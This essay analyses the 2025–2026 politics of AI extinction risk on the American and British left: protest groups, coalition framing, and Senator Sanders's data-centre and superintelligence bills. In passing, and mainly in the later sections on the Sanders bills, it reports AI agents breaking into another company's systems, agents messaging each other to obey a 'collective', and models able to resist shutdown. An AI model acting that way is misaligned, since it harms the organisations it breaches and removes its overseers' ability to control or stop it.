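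Data centres are the most popular target, with two-thirds of Americans opposed to building any more of them in the country. People who oppose data centres may not be allies of those who oppose superintelligence. *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, from the left-leaning site TPM, calls the two groups "two distinct channels of opposition directed at the same thing". A neighbour who objects to noise and electricity bills may be content if the company pays for the power or moves the building somewhere else, where it can train the same model.

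An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would randomly give each of several thousand Democrats one of the four leaflets, then ask whether they support a ban on superintelligence and measures that match their leaflet, such as retraining for the jobs leaflet. If the jobs leaflet raised support for retraining but didn't change support for the ban, spillover would look doubtful. The researchers should ask again a few weeks later, because an effect that disappears by then won't help win a vote.

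### Abstract language and hidden aims

Bracy, whose organisation TechEquity leads more than 40 left-leaning groups in California, criticises the left for talking in abstractions. "Algorithmic bias" and "surveillance capitalism" mean little to most people, she writes, and progressives answer personal fears with "governance frameworks and economic theories". She thinks the right does better because it talks about children, relationships and the dignity of work. She says the most compelling argument she has heard for regulating AI came from Steve Bannon. She doubts the left has a story to tell, even if it had the money for a national campaign, because its work "lacks soul".

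The message test partly supports Bracy, since jobs and children did well and inequality did badly. But people aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality, and so many Democrats call it a high risk that the word evidently means something to them. Bracy wants progressives to take up questions such as what consciousness is and what it means to be human when machines can imitate us. These questions may move people deeply, but they aren't obviously more concrete than surveillance capitalism, and they remain untested, since none of the six themes covered them.

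Choosing a different frame for each audience is manipulative if the speaker uses a claim she thinks is false, exploits a mistake she knows the audience is making, or hides what she wants them to support. The choice alone can't be wrong, as other people will object, because nobody can say everything at once. A doctor who tells one smoker about cancer and another about the cost of cigarettes has deceived neither of them.

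*From Catastrophic to Concrete* is open to the second charge. It explains that people judge how common an event is by how easily they remember an example, so a teenager's death after conversations with a chatbot may seem more common than it is. It then recommends such stories for raising concern "regardless of how common they may be". The deaths are real, and parents have every right to campaign about them. But a strategist who chooses a story because it will make people overestimate a danger is taking advantage of them, even if the law she wants is good.

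Hidden aims are easier to avoid. A campaigner can ask whether a worker who signed a petition about jobs would feel cheated on learning that its sponsors mainly wanted to prevent extinction. He probably wouldn't mind if the petition openly asked for a ban on superintelligence, since he could judge that demand before signing. He would have good reason to mind if it asked for help with retraining and the sponsors used his name to lobby for a ban. Sanders is hard to fault here because, although his December speech covered jobs, privacy, children and democracy, he said openly that the future of the human race worried him most.

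Openness probably matters more on the left than elsewhere, because many people there already suspect that talk of AI risk serves someone's hidden purpose. A union would have some evidence for that suspicion if it learned that its partners had recruited it with one argument while believing another.

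## Protest and youth groups: one demand or many

A group campaigning against extinction risk from AI can demand a single measure, usually a pause or a ban on the most advanced AI, or it can add demands about jobs, art, surveillance, energy and discrimination. PauseAI US demands only a pause and accepts anyone who wants one, whatever their reason. Its members include people afraid of extinction, artists angry about copyright, actors who want to protect their digital likenesses, and diplomats worried about inequality between rich and poor countries.

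PauseAI UK, a separate organisation, wants the same pause but presents itself as a movement about future AI that equals or surpasses people. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, its director, Joseph Miller (2026), says this focus lets the group work on the worst dangers and grow faster than movements against existing harms. He considers unemployment and killer robots important in themselves, and also a way to introduce the subject of extinction.

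### Recruits, clarity, allies and enemies

A single demand, such as a halt to training more powerful models, is easy to check because companies have either stopped or they haven't. Broad aims are more popular but harder to enforce, because a minister could agree with them and change nothing. Real Media's *Pull the Plug* cites a representative poll in which around nine in ten Britons wanted AI development to put fairness, safety and benefit to society ahead of economic gain, speed and international competition.

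Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI's global organisation, adds that a precise demand makes it harder for hostile politicians to take a movement over. That is plausible, but a precise demand doesn't determine what a march is about, because speakers can spend the event on other issues without changing the demand.

Most of PauseAI's members consider themselves techno-optimists, according to PauseAI's *FAQ*, and its proposal would leave almost all existing AI legal. Some members might stay away from its protests if the group also campaigned against AI-generated images. But a pause on new models would leave an illustrator's work in the models already trained on it, so she would gain little unless the group also made demands about copyright.

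Adding demands doesn't guarantee recruits. One organiser, who spent about a year at PauseAI, at first expected people who joined for other reasons to eventually accept the extinction argument, as some people who give up meat for the climate come to care about animals. But when PauseAI got its material into Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with about 80,000 members, nobody responded. Its copyright campaigns also drew little attention. The organiser now wants the group to lead with extinction in everything it does.

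But a post from strangers is a poor test of a coalition. In a 1986 study, the sociologist Doug McAdam compared people who took part in Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign, with people who applied but withdrew. The two groups differed mainly in their ties to other participants and their experience of organising, not in how strongly they believed in the cause. If the same is true of AI, an artists' union that brings its own members will raise turnout at a march more than leaflets about art will.

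New allies can also bring new opponents. A group that fights data centres can expect help from neighbours and climate campaigners, and perhaps hostility from the construction unions whose members build them. PauseAI's *Communication Strategy* tells members to support no party and to take no position as a group on anything except AI. This helps PauseAI appeal to conservatives, but it is hard to enforce at a protest. Outside OpenAI's offices in early 2024, the speaker who most impressed one observer condemned AI companies for violence against Palestinians.

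### PauseAI, Stop AI, ControlAI and Encode

The best-known groups differ in how drastic a measure they want and in what they will do to get it.

| Group | Founded | Main demand | Tactics | Size or support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | May 2023, Utrecht | A treaty pausing the most powerful general AI until it is provably safe and under democratic control | Legal protests, emails to representatives, briefings | More than 15 national groups by mid-2026 |
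| Stop AI | 2024, San Francisco Bay Area | A permanent ban on general AI and superintelligence | Blocking company entrances, accepting arrest | No reliable figure |
| ControlAI | 2023, London | An international ban on superintelligence | Briefing lawmakers, advertising, helping people write to them | More than 100 British parliamentarians by December 2025 |
| Encode | July 2020, California | Laws against both present and catastrophic harms | Lobbying, legal filings, student organising | About 1,000 students in some 30 countries, by its own count in 2023 |

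According to PauseAI's *About Us*, the group began when Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold because of the existential risk from AI. The group says deepfakes, job losses and surveillance are real harms that will get worse as AI becomes more powerful. Its *Core messaging and talking points* advises spokespeople to start with things people already see, such as AI replacing customer service workers, and then to say that this is only the beginning. Someone wrongly refused benefits by a computer program may find this unsatisfying, because that program would stay in use during the pause PauseAI wants.

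PauseAI's leaders think politicians already have the arguments but lack voters who care. Saskia Bricmont, a Green member of the European Parliament, told a PauseAI conference in February 2026 that she agreed but needed more public support. PauseAI has little money to build that support. Its global organisation has run on less than $600,000 since 2023, a tiny fraction of Coefficient Giving's grants for work on advanced AI. Miller estimates that the British chapter has about 20 volunteers who do more than three hours of background work a month, and perhaps 100 who turn up fairly reliably.

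Stop AI goes further in both its demand and its tactics. Its members have blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and planned to plead necessity in court, arguing that they broke the law to prevent a greater harm. American courts generally expect that harm to be imminent, and extinction in five or ten years is hard to present that way. The defendants therefore also planned to testify about other harms, which suggests that a group with one demand may need to give a court several reasons for it.

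Stop AI has also faced the threat of violence from within. In November 2025 it said it had expelled one of its founders after he assaulted another member and made remarks renouncing non-violence. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. After later attacks on Sam Altman and his home, PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* called such acts morally wrong and opposed to everything the group wants.

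PauseAI's national chapters use its name under a licence that the global organisation can withdraw, and the group refuses to ally with anyone it expects to encourage violence. It is also wary of general hostility to AI, which it thinks is more likely to turn nasty than a narrower message. But a narrow message can be dangerous too, because someone who believes a company is about to kill everyone can easily decide that almost anything is justified. Rules and expulsions probably do more to prevent this than the breadth of the platform does.

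ControlAI has narrowed its message. In early 2024 it campaigned for a ban on deepfakes, a present harm that worries feminists, actors and fraud investigators. That October it published *A Narrow Path*, a plan whose first step is to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, and it has since concentrated on that goal. It relies on persuading legislators one at a time, so it has less need than PauseAI for a crowd of supporters who agree with each other.

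Encode went in the opposite direction. Sneha Revanur founded it as Encode Justice when she was 15 to oppose Proposition 25, a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with predictions of whether a defendant would reoffend or miss court. Four years earlier, ProPublica had found racial bias in software that made such predictions. Voters rejected the measure in November 2020, though Encode Justice deserves little of the credit, since the bail industry also opposed it and had far more money. The group then took up facial recognition and other surveillance.

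By May 2024 the group had expanded its demands into a platform called *AI 2030*, which covered fundamental rights, jobs and human relationships. The platform also included a ban on fully automated weapons and international cooperation against catastrophic risks. The same year, the group co-sponsored the California bill on catastrophic risk that Governor Newsom vetoed. It later dropped "Justice" from its name, which may make it more appealing to Republicans, but it kept working on present harms. In January 2025 it joined a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission about Replika, a companion chatbot.

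Encode could combine the two causes fairly easily because it asks for laws, and a law on testing or liability can cover both biased and dangerous programs. Combining them has still brought it an awkward ally in Elon Musk and a powerful opponent in OpenAI. In December 2024 Encode backed Musk's attempt in court to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode the following year, looking for links to Musk. Encode denied that he funded it, but a group that wants to be heard on the left would prefer not to face that question.

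### The London march of February 2026

On Saturday 28 February 2026, people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms marched together from OpenAI's London office past those of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. PauseAI UK organised the march with Pull the Plug, a group set up at the end of 2025. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, the group's founders were Frieda Lurken, who had helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, who had worked as a story editor in film. Assemble, which campaigns for citizens' assemblies, also took part, and Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) lists Mad Youth Organise as another partner.

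The organisers kept their demands separate. PauseAI wanted the head of every AI company to support a pause "in principle", meaning that the company would stop if all the others did and independent auditors checked. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would. Pull the Plug wanted citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how AI should develop, and its *March Against The Machines* invited people to march against technology that was stripping lives of creativity, security and connection. PauseAI called the event an "AI Safety March" on one sign-up page and used Pull the Plug's combative title on another.

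Transformer estimated that about 300 people were there at the peak. PauseAI (2026) said "more than 300", and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the assembly that followed. Only an Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote of "thousands". Miller calls even 300 highly uncertain, because nobody could see the whole crowd at once.

It is also unclear which group brought more of the marchers. Miller says the two groups were equally represented and PauseAI had more sign-ups. But one marcher, also going by sign-ups, guessed that there were three Pull the Plug supporters for every PauseAI supporter. Many people had come for both groups.

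Transformer's reporter found that marchers often brought up data centres and water. A picture-book illustrator had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything", and a computing graduate was worried about the scenario in Nick Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment.

Some of the marchers disliked the groups they were marching with. One, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone but is otherwise enthusiastic about AI, heard speeches against monopolies and nuclear power and thought the event amounted to generic left-wing hostility to big technology companies. He came away liking PauseAI but unlikely to join another march it held with a group he disliked. A chant telling "techbros" to get back in the basement started a long argument in PauseAI UK's online chat. *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* makes the opposite complaint, that speakers and organisers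 used "doomer" rhetoric and hyped AI as a transformative technology.

Accounts of the closing assembly differ. PauseAI says that people who came because of current harms arrived at the idea of a pause on their own. The marcher who disliked the speeches remembers extinction coming first in a long list of worries, and people at one table reporting that they could agree only that people should be able to hide the AI button in WhatsApp. Both accounts could be true of different tables. An assembly of protesters isn't evidence of what the public thinks, though it may help the protesters get to know one another and come back.

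The march was much larger than PauseAI's protest outside DeepMind the previous summer, which drew a few dozen people, and this suggests the coalition succeeded. PauseAI UK's next big London march, on 21 November 2026, was probably larger still. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports hundreds of people, and CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reports about a thousand. All three marchers quoted by Yeni Şafak talked about extinction or danger to all humanity. The joint march may have recruited some of this crowd, or the break-in at Hugging Face may have frightened them into coming, but the head counts are too few and too rough to separate the two effects.

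The record in San Francisco is less encouraging for a narrow message. In spring 2026, roughly 150 people joined a march there held by the group Stop the AI Race. One of the speakers writes in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* that most of the marchers thought AI quite likely to kill everyone, that they had mostly skipped earlier protests such as PauseAI's, and that virtually all of them personally knew someone else who was going. On 14 November, after a summer of rogue agents and a well-publicised resignation, the same group drew about 150 people to OpenAI's headquarters to call for a treaty between the United States and China banning superintelligence, AFP reported. The group had announced rallies in about 20 cities, so its total support was larger, but the crowd in the industry's home city had not visibly grown despite a clear demand and an alarming summer.

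### Accidents or layoffs

Miller says that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests has doubled about every seven months, though he warns against taking the number literally. He imagines a march of a million people as one route to a pause. At that rate, attendance would grow from 300 in February 2026 to a million in late 2032, so he expects a serious AI disaster, short of extinction, to bring people out sooner.

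A critic gave the plan a 0.5 per cent chance of working. He multiplied a 50 per cent chance that protests keep growing by a 10 per cent chance of a suitable disaster and a 10 per cent chance that a government responds. Miller put the chance of the disaster at about 30 per cent and pointed out that a government is much more likely to act after one. If it acted half the time, the plan's chance of working would be 7.5 per cent. There is little evidence for any of these numbers, but in both estimates the plan depends heavily on a disaster happening.

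Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, published in the journal Philosophy of AI, think that mass layoffs would be a better basis for a lasting ban. They are replying to a proposal in the same journal to let accidents happen and use the alarm. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Governments will ban advanced AI, and keep enforcing the ban, only under strong and lasting political pressure.
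2. Accidents may not create that pressure. Companies can dismiss a small one as a glitch, a huge one may come too late, and a deceptive AI may cause none until it is too strong to stop.
3. Rapid automation, or the expectation of it, will threaten workers in many countries at once.
4. Unions, joined by small businesses and others with a lot to lose, will turn the anger into a demand to freeze AI.
5. A freeze that protects jobs will also stop the research that could lead to extinction.

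The events of 2026 count both for and against the second step. Warning accidents happened, and before mass unemployment, although Sterri and Skjelbred think the biggest problem with relying on such accidents is that they might not happen. But Meta blamed its own incident on a misconfiguration, which is the kind of excuse Sterri and Skjelbred predict.

On the third step, they concede that job losses must come quickly, since workers who lose their jobs gradually may find others, accept small concessions or blame themselves. They seem to be conceding a lot, because members of the Seismic Foundation's focus groups often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

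They cite the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, as evidence of the power of workers' anger. But the government sent in troops and made machine-breaking a capital crime, and the machines stayed in use. A worldwide ban would also need the cooperation of China, where independent trade unions are illegal. Chinese leaders may have their own reasons to restrict AI, but pressure from a free labour movement is unlikely to be one of them.

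The last step is the weakest. Workers lose their jobs when employers use AI, not when a laboratory trains it, so they could reasonably settle for a tax on automation, a shorter working week or a ban on replacing staff. Sterri and Skjelbred reject policies that only slow automation, partly because investors could keep funding dangerous research in the meantime. The same objection applies to most of what angry workers would probably demand. Their anger will also come too late if AI becomes dangerous before employers adopt it widely. Sterri and Skjelbred reasonably answer that investors won't keep paying unless companies sell products along the way, but a product can be very profitable without causing mass unemployment.

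They also suggest that, in the short run, campaigners might have to support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income, because "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion." They admit that this is ethically dubious and could bring authoritarian governments to power. They defend it by arguing that society normally lets firms automate because nearly everyone benefits in the long run.

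A firm that replaces a clerk with software loses nothing if she finds a better job the next day, but a campaigner who hastened the change to make her angry needs her to suffer. The campaigner would then ask for a freeze that gives up some of the long-run benefit. Sterri and Skjelbred recognize that the plan might fail if it became public. A union that discovered it would have good reason to stop talking to people who warn about extinction.

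In 2026 PauseAI appealed to workers with a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job". It used the fear of unemployment to introduce the larger danger, and stated its real concern in the title. PauseAI's French chapter held demonstrations in three cities, gathered more than 70 testimonies and found six partner organisations. Supporters sent an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers, far fewer than a national union could produce if it wanted the same pause.

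## Progressive politicians who take up extinction risk

Over about a year, Senator Bernie Sanders moved from other worries about AI to the fear of extinction, a shift that one PauseAI organiser had hoped to see in recruits. In December 2025 he wanted to stop the construction of data centres, mainly because of what AI might do to workers. By December 2026 he had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and that month he told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" that threatened the existence of the human race.

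### From data centres to the human race

In December 2025 more than 200 organisations, led by the environmental group Food and Water Watch, asked the leaders of Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres because of their effect on electricity bills and the climate. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that Sanders was the first lawmaker to support them. His reasons were mostly about work and who holds power. In a post of 16 December, which WCBM reproduces, he said a moratorium would "give democracy a chance to catch up" and make the technology benefit everyone, "not just the 1%". The Independent quotes him asking how people would feed their families if, as Bill Gates has predicted, they "won't be needed for most things".

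In February, Sanders spent several days in California talking to industry leaders, particularly about working people (VTDigger's *Bernie heads to California to talk AI with tech leaders* (2026)). He then told students at Stanford that this was the "most dangerous moment in the modern history of this country". The dangers he described there were mass automation and loneliness. He mentioned a Washington restaurant that offered a Valentine's Day special for people and their "AI buddies", and asked what happens to people who rely on a program for emotional support. Gambino, in *‘Slow this thing down’*, also quotes him as saying that AI and robotics are "neither good nor bad" and that the question is who will benefit. That position is hard to reconcile with the permanent ban on one kind of AI that he proposed in September.

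By March Sanders was including extinction among his concerns about AI, usually last. When he presented his data centre bill to reporters, he discussed jobs, young people's mental health, privacy and fake images of politicians before saying that leading scientists had told him AI might soon operate beyond human control. He used much the same order in his Wall Street Journal column, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, where he asks six times how the country can "rush forward" with AI and cites the risk to the human race the sixth time. He may have put it last for emphasis, though, and his office's announcement of the bill began with the safety of humanity. In June he returned to economic concerns with a bill for a public wealth fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies.

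In August, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Sanders wrote to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, telling them to "stop building machines that humans cannot control" and threatening legislation if they didn't (Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development* (2026)). He announced a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, introduced it on 23 September, and argued for it again in The Atlantic in October.

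Common Dreams (2026), in its account of Sanders's December speech, lists extinction first, followed by lesser dangers to jobs, privacy, children and democracy. Sanders also pointed to recent disruptions of air travel, banking and email, along with a reported rise in AI-assisted attacks, and said that they might be "the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns". He conceded that his critics could be right and that AI might develop safely without new laws, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". That is a good rule when caution means giving up little. A permanent ban might deprive the world of some medicines that only a superintelligence could have found, so his argument requires the danger to be reasonably likely, not just possible.

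### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

Sanders introduced the first bill on 25 March with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York, who was to sponsor it in the House. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), opens with findings, statements of fact that Congress would adopt with the law. The first finding lists ten warnings about AI. Six are about machines replacing workers, including a prediction by the head of Ford that AI will eliminate half of American white-collar jobs within a decade. Another is Larry Ellison's remark that constant surveillance will keep citizens on their best behaviour. Only one is plainly about extinction, Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will wipe us out.

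The second finding lists people who have asked for regulation or a pause. Its last entry quotes a statement, supported by Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, that calls for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public accepts it. The idea of a ban was therefore available to Sanders six months before he proposed one.

The bill would stop anyone from starting or continuing to build an AI data centre, or upgrading an existing one. It defines an AI data centre as any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and also includes sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI. Companies could keep running existing centres and training models in them.

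Construction could resume only after Congress had passed one or more laws that ended the moratorium by name and ensured three things:

- The government approves AI products before their release, so that they don't threaten working families' health and well-being, privacy and civil rights, or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the economic gains, with policies to prevent AI from displacing them and to spread the companies' wealth.
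- New data centres don't raise household bills or worsen climate change, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and go ahead only where the affected community agrees.

Taken literally, these conditions might never be met, since no law can guarantee that a huge data centre adds nothing to climate change. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them, because one Congress can't bind the next. The conditions are best understood as what Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want in return for letting construction continue.

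The bill would also ban exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, require union jobs at data centres, so the ban could cut off many American allies as well as China. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the ban is meant to stop countries from racing to be the first to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs or to build "an AI that destroys the planet".

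People who mainly fear extinction have reason to find the bill inadequate. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* objects that construction is only one part of the supply chain for superintelligence, that better algorithms can make up for a lack of data centres, and that Chinese companies such as Alibaba are openly pursuing the same goal. It calls a domestic ban on data centres "unilateral disarmament". The export ban partly answers this by making it harder for American companies to move abroad, but it wouldn't stop a Chinese company that used Chinese chips. The bill's safety review would also have missed a test like OpenAI's in July, because it covers products before release.

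The bill also offers little to readers who care most about discrimination. It mentions "civil rights" once, in the first condition, and doesn't mention biased hiring software or police facial recognition. Ocasio-Cortez was more specific when she announced the bill, citing immigration officers using AI to watch Americans, sexual deepfakes of women and children, and rising electricity bills. She also referred to the "existential harm AI poses to our society", using "existential", as Kamala Harris did in 2023, for harms that people already suffer.

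### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced the second bill with Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The sponsors have described the systems it would ban in two ways. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across "a broad range" of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. In their release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the system must *exceed* human abilities, and across "most domains". Under both versions, a system also counts if it is capable of disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing the American government.

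Whether superintelligence must "match" or "exceed" human abilities could determine whether it already exists. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. A prosecutor could argue that such a model matches people across a broad range of tasks, but it would be much harder to argue that it exceeds them in most.

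In November the libertarian magazine Reason raised a similar objection. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) says that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The sponsors' release partly supports this objection. It says that existing models can hack into computers, create new viruses and automate AI research, and Casar says that the bill would immediately halt some of these abilities. He and Sanders could fairly reply, as a matter of policy, that they do want to restrict some of today's AI, but a criminal law must still define clearly what programmers may not build.

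Besides the permanent ban, the bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and a procedure for reviewing models. Companies would then need the government's permission to develop, distribute or deploy a qualifying model, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could inspect models and order dangerous ones to be modified, shut down or removed from the internet. It would monitor advanced systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", including tests inside a company, which closes the gap in the March bill.

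Sanders and Casar also softened one provision, at least in their descriptions of it. In the 3 September announcement from Sanders's office, the ban covered systems able to subvert shutdown commands. In the later release, the department would supervise the removal of that ability. This seems sensible, since a developer may be able to repair a model that resists shutdown.

Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide says this applies to both company decision-makers and people outside companies if they break the law recklessly. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", losing their permission to operate and forfeiting the assets and intellectual property involved.

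The two bills differ greatly in how they treat present harms. The right-hand column follows the sponsors' summary and release.

| | Data centre bill, March | Superintelligence bill, September |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control or extinction | One of ten warnings, and one purpose of the product review | The main ground |
| Jobs | Six of ten warnings, and a condition for lifting the halt | Absent |
| Privacy and civil rights | One warning about surveillance, and one purpose of the review | Absent |
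| Electricity bills and climate | Conditions for lifting the halt | Absent |

Sanders has in effect put the narrow demand and the broad ones in separate bills. This addresses the problem that divides protest groups, because a colleague can vote for the ban without accepting his views on unions. It also means that the ban would do nothing for a worker unfairly dismissed by software, unless that software was among the most advanced.

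Some employees of AI companies support the ban. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, as saying that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could turn out either wonderfully or disastrously. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course.

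The most common objection in Washington is that China would carry on while America stopped. Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, whose communism he detested. The bill would make such an agreement official American policy and use export controls to support it. Reagan's treaty shows that enemies can agree when both are frightened, but inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can tell what a data centre is computing. Sanders also faces a president, Donald Trump, who does not want to negotiate the ban. The day before Sanders introduced the bill, Trump told the United Nations that AI would be renamed "super intelligence", which could make it harder to explain what the bill forbids.

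### Divisions among Democrats

Sanders and Casar want to stop superintelligence itself. People who doubt that machines will rebel can still accept Casar's argument, because he warns of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI." He also complains that the most advanced AI is less regulated than the average food truck.

Ocasio-Cortez has concentrated on data centres. In August, after Sanders wrote to the companies, Axios asked her office about his call to halt AI (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*). Her chief of staff said she was leading the data centre bill in the House and declined to comment on the halt. The superintelligence bill did not exist yet, so this response isn't evidence that she opposes it. Maxwell Frost of Florida and Pramila Jayapal of Washington have also supported a moratorium on data centres.

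Ro Khanna, a progressive who represents Silicon Valley, appeared with Sanders at Stanford in February and disagreed with him about the remedy. Khanna wanted to "steer" AI without a moratorium, and recommended what he called a Singapore model for data centres, emphasising renewable energy and efficient water use. By August he supported a pause in parts of Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, where he said companies had forced data centres on communities. He didn't directly answer the question about halting AI, but said its development should follow the principles in the pope's encyclical.

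Khanna's two positions can be reconciled. If the danger is that billionaires take the profits and spoil the neighbourhood, the government can tax them, regulate them and refuse permission for particular sites. Steering AI makes sense as long as somebody can control it. Sanders claimed in September that soon nobody will, and seven principles for sharing wealth wouldn't prevent that.

Most of the party's likely presidential candidates avoided the issue. Axios asked nearly 20 of them whether they supported Sanders's demand that companies stop building machines humans can't control, and only one gave a direct answer. About half, including Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg, didn't respond. Hardly any criticised the halt, but none endorsed it. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest when he said, "A pause is fine — but then what?" He meant that the country should use the time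 to plan its energy supply.

Others preferred to talk about who pays for data centres. Senators Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker pointed to a bill that would make the centres cover their own energy costs. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois had withdrawn tax breaks he once favoured. In September, as worry about AI grew, two governors took steps that fall well short of a ban. Wes Moore of Maryland published a plan for regulating AI, and Newsom ordered officials to speed up a Californian law on independent oversight of AI companies.

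Sanders blames Congress's inaction on money, saying the industry has spent more than $185 million to keep the government from acting. The pollster Adam Carlson, a progressive himself, called Democrats "overly cautious" and suspected that the possible candidates were waiting for the midterm elections. Some of them may also be silent because they doubt the danger or think a halt would give China the lead.

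Progressives want to make it harder for politicians to stay silent about superintelligence. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reports that they regard the bill as a top priority for Congress and for potential presidential candidates, who Sanders says "have got to start talking about it now". Sanders has some reason for confidence, because most of the Democrats whom reporters asked about his proposed moratorium on data centres rejected it at first, but by August candidates in both parties were campaigning for state versions.

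### Data centres in the midterms

That success may not carry over to superintelligence, since neighbours can object to a data centre's noise and cost without fearing the AI it runs. By March, according to Sanders's office, more than 100 communities had passed moratoriums on data centres and 12 states were considering them. Good Jobs First, which monitors economic development, counted at least 11 states. New York has since passed a one-year moratorium on the largest centres.

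These decisions are weak evidence of concern about human extinction. In a February poll, respondents choosing between pairs of concerns about data centres picked utility costs 64 per cent of the time and energy consumption 59 per cent of the time.

Candidates from both parties opposed data centres in the midterm campaign. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, supported a one-year moratorium, and Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, supported a pause. Amy Acton, the Democratic candidate for governor of Ohio, wanted a conditional moratorium. None of them was asking for a ban on superintelligence. Carlson worried that Vice-President JD Vance might adopt the moratorium before any leading Democrat except Ocasio-Cortez, which would make the other Democrats look slow.

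In a fundraising appeal, Common Dreams called the elections of 3 November a "landslide" for Democrats and attributed the result to anger at corruption and greed. Even if that is right, the result is weak evidence of voters' views on AI, because a voter who hated data centres didn't always have to vote for a Democrat. It may still affect Sanders's bill, which will lapse with the old Congress. He plans to reintroduce it in January, when a more Democratic Congress might at least give it a hearing, but Trump will remain in office for two more years and could veto it if it passed.

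### Why Sanders changed his emphasis

Pressure from constituents doesn't explain Sanders's change of mind very well. He won a new six-year term in 2024. The polls he cited in March were about jobs, regulation, data centres and whether AI would do more harm than good, and none was about extinction. Voters who worry about AI tend to worry less about extinction than about other things, so following them would have kept him focused on electricity bills and employment. He did ask Vermonters for their opinions in a letter published on 25 August, *Sen. Sanders seeks Vermonters’ views on AI, robotics technology* (Sanders, 2026), but he had already told the companies to stop by then.

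Contact with researchers fits the earlier part of the change better. In March Sanders attributed the warning about loss of control to conversations with leading scientists, and his column quotes Hinton and Bengio. Meetings with industry leaders seem to have had less immediate effect, since he talked mostly about work and loneliness after his visit to California in February. But he may have sought out researchers because he was already worried, in which case they supplied arguments for that concern.

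The break-ins best explain the timing. Sanders sent his letter weeks after them, and the announcement of the ban relied on them heavily. It quoted messages the OpenAI agents had sent one another, such as "We should obey collective", and cited the incidents at Anthropic and Meta. The bill's summary names two dangerous abilities, hacking without authorisation and resisting shutdown, and both reflect the summer's events. The announcement also said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised to stop or delay their work if it got ahead of their safeguards, and that none had taken meaningful steps to keep the promise. OpenAI had paused some training in August, though presumably not in a way that would satisfy Sanders.

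His hostility to concentrated wealth helps to explain why extinction was easy for him to take up. Someone who already believes that a few rich men decide everyone's wages can easily believe that they also decide whether everyone survives. Jacobin's *Bernie and AOC Pump the Brakes on Artificial Intelligence* presented the March bill as a continuation of his old fight, and described AI in the hands of oligarchs as the accumulation of power in its "most radical, existential form". But his hostility can't explain the change by itself, because it was the same before and after. He complained about the 1 per cent in December 2025 and about "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" in September 2026.

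Khanna talks about a "new gilded age" and "oligarchic capture", and he attended meetings with the same executives in February, but he favors steering AI development rather than banning it. Anti-oligarchy politics can evidently support a demand for a ban but doesn't require one. Khanna represents the district where many of these companies' employees live, so constituents may explain his caution better than they explain Sanders's alarm.

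### Whose story is it?

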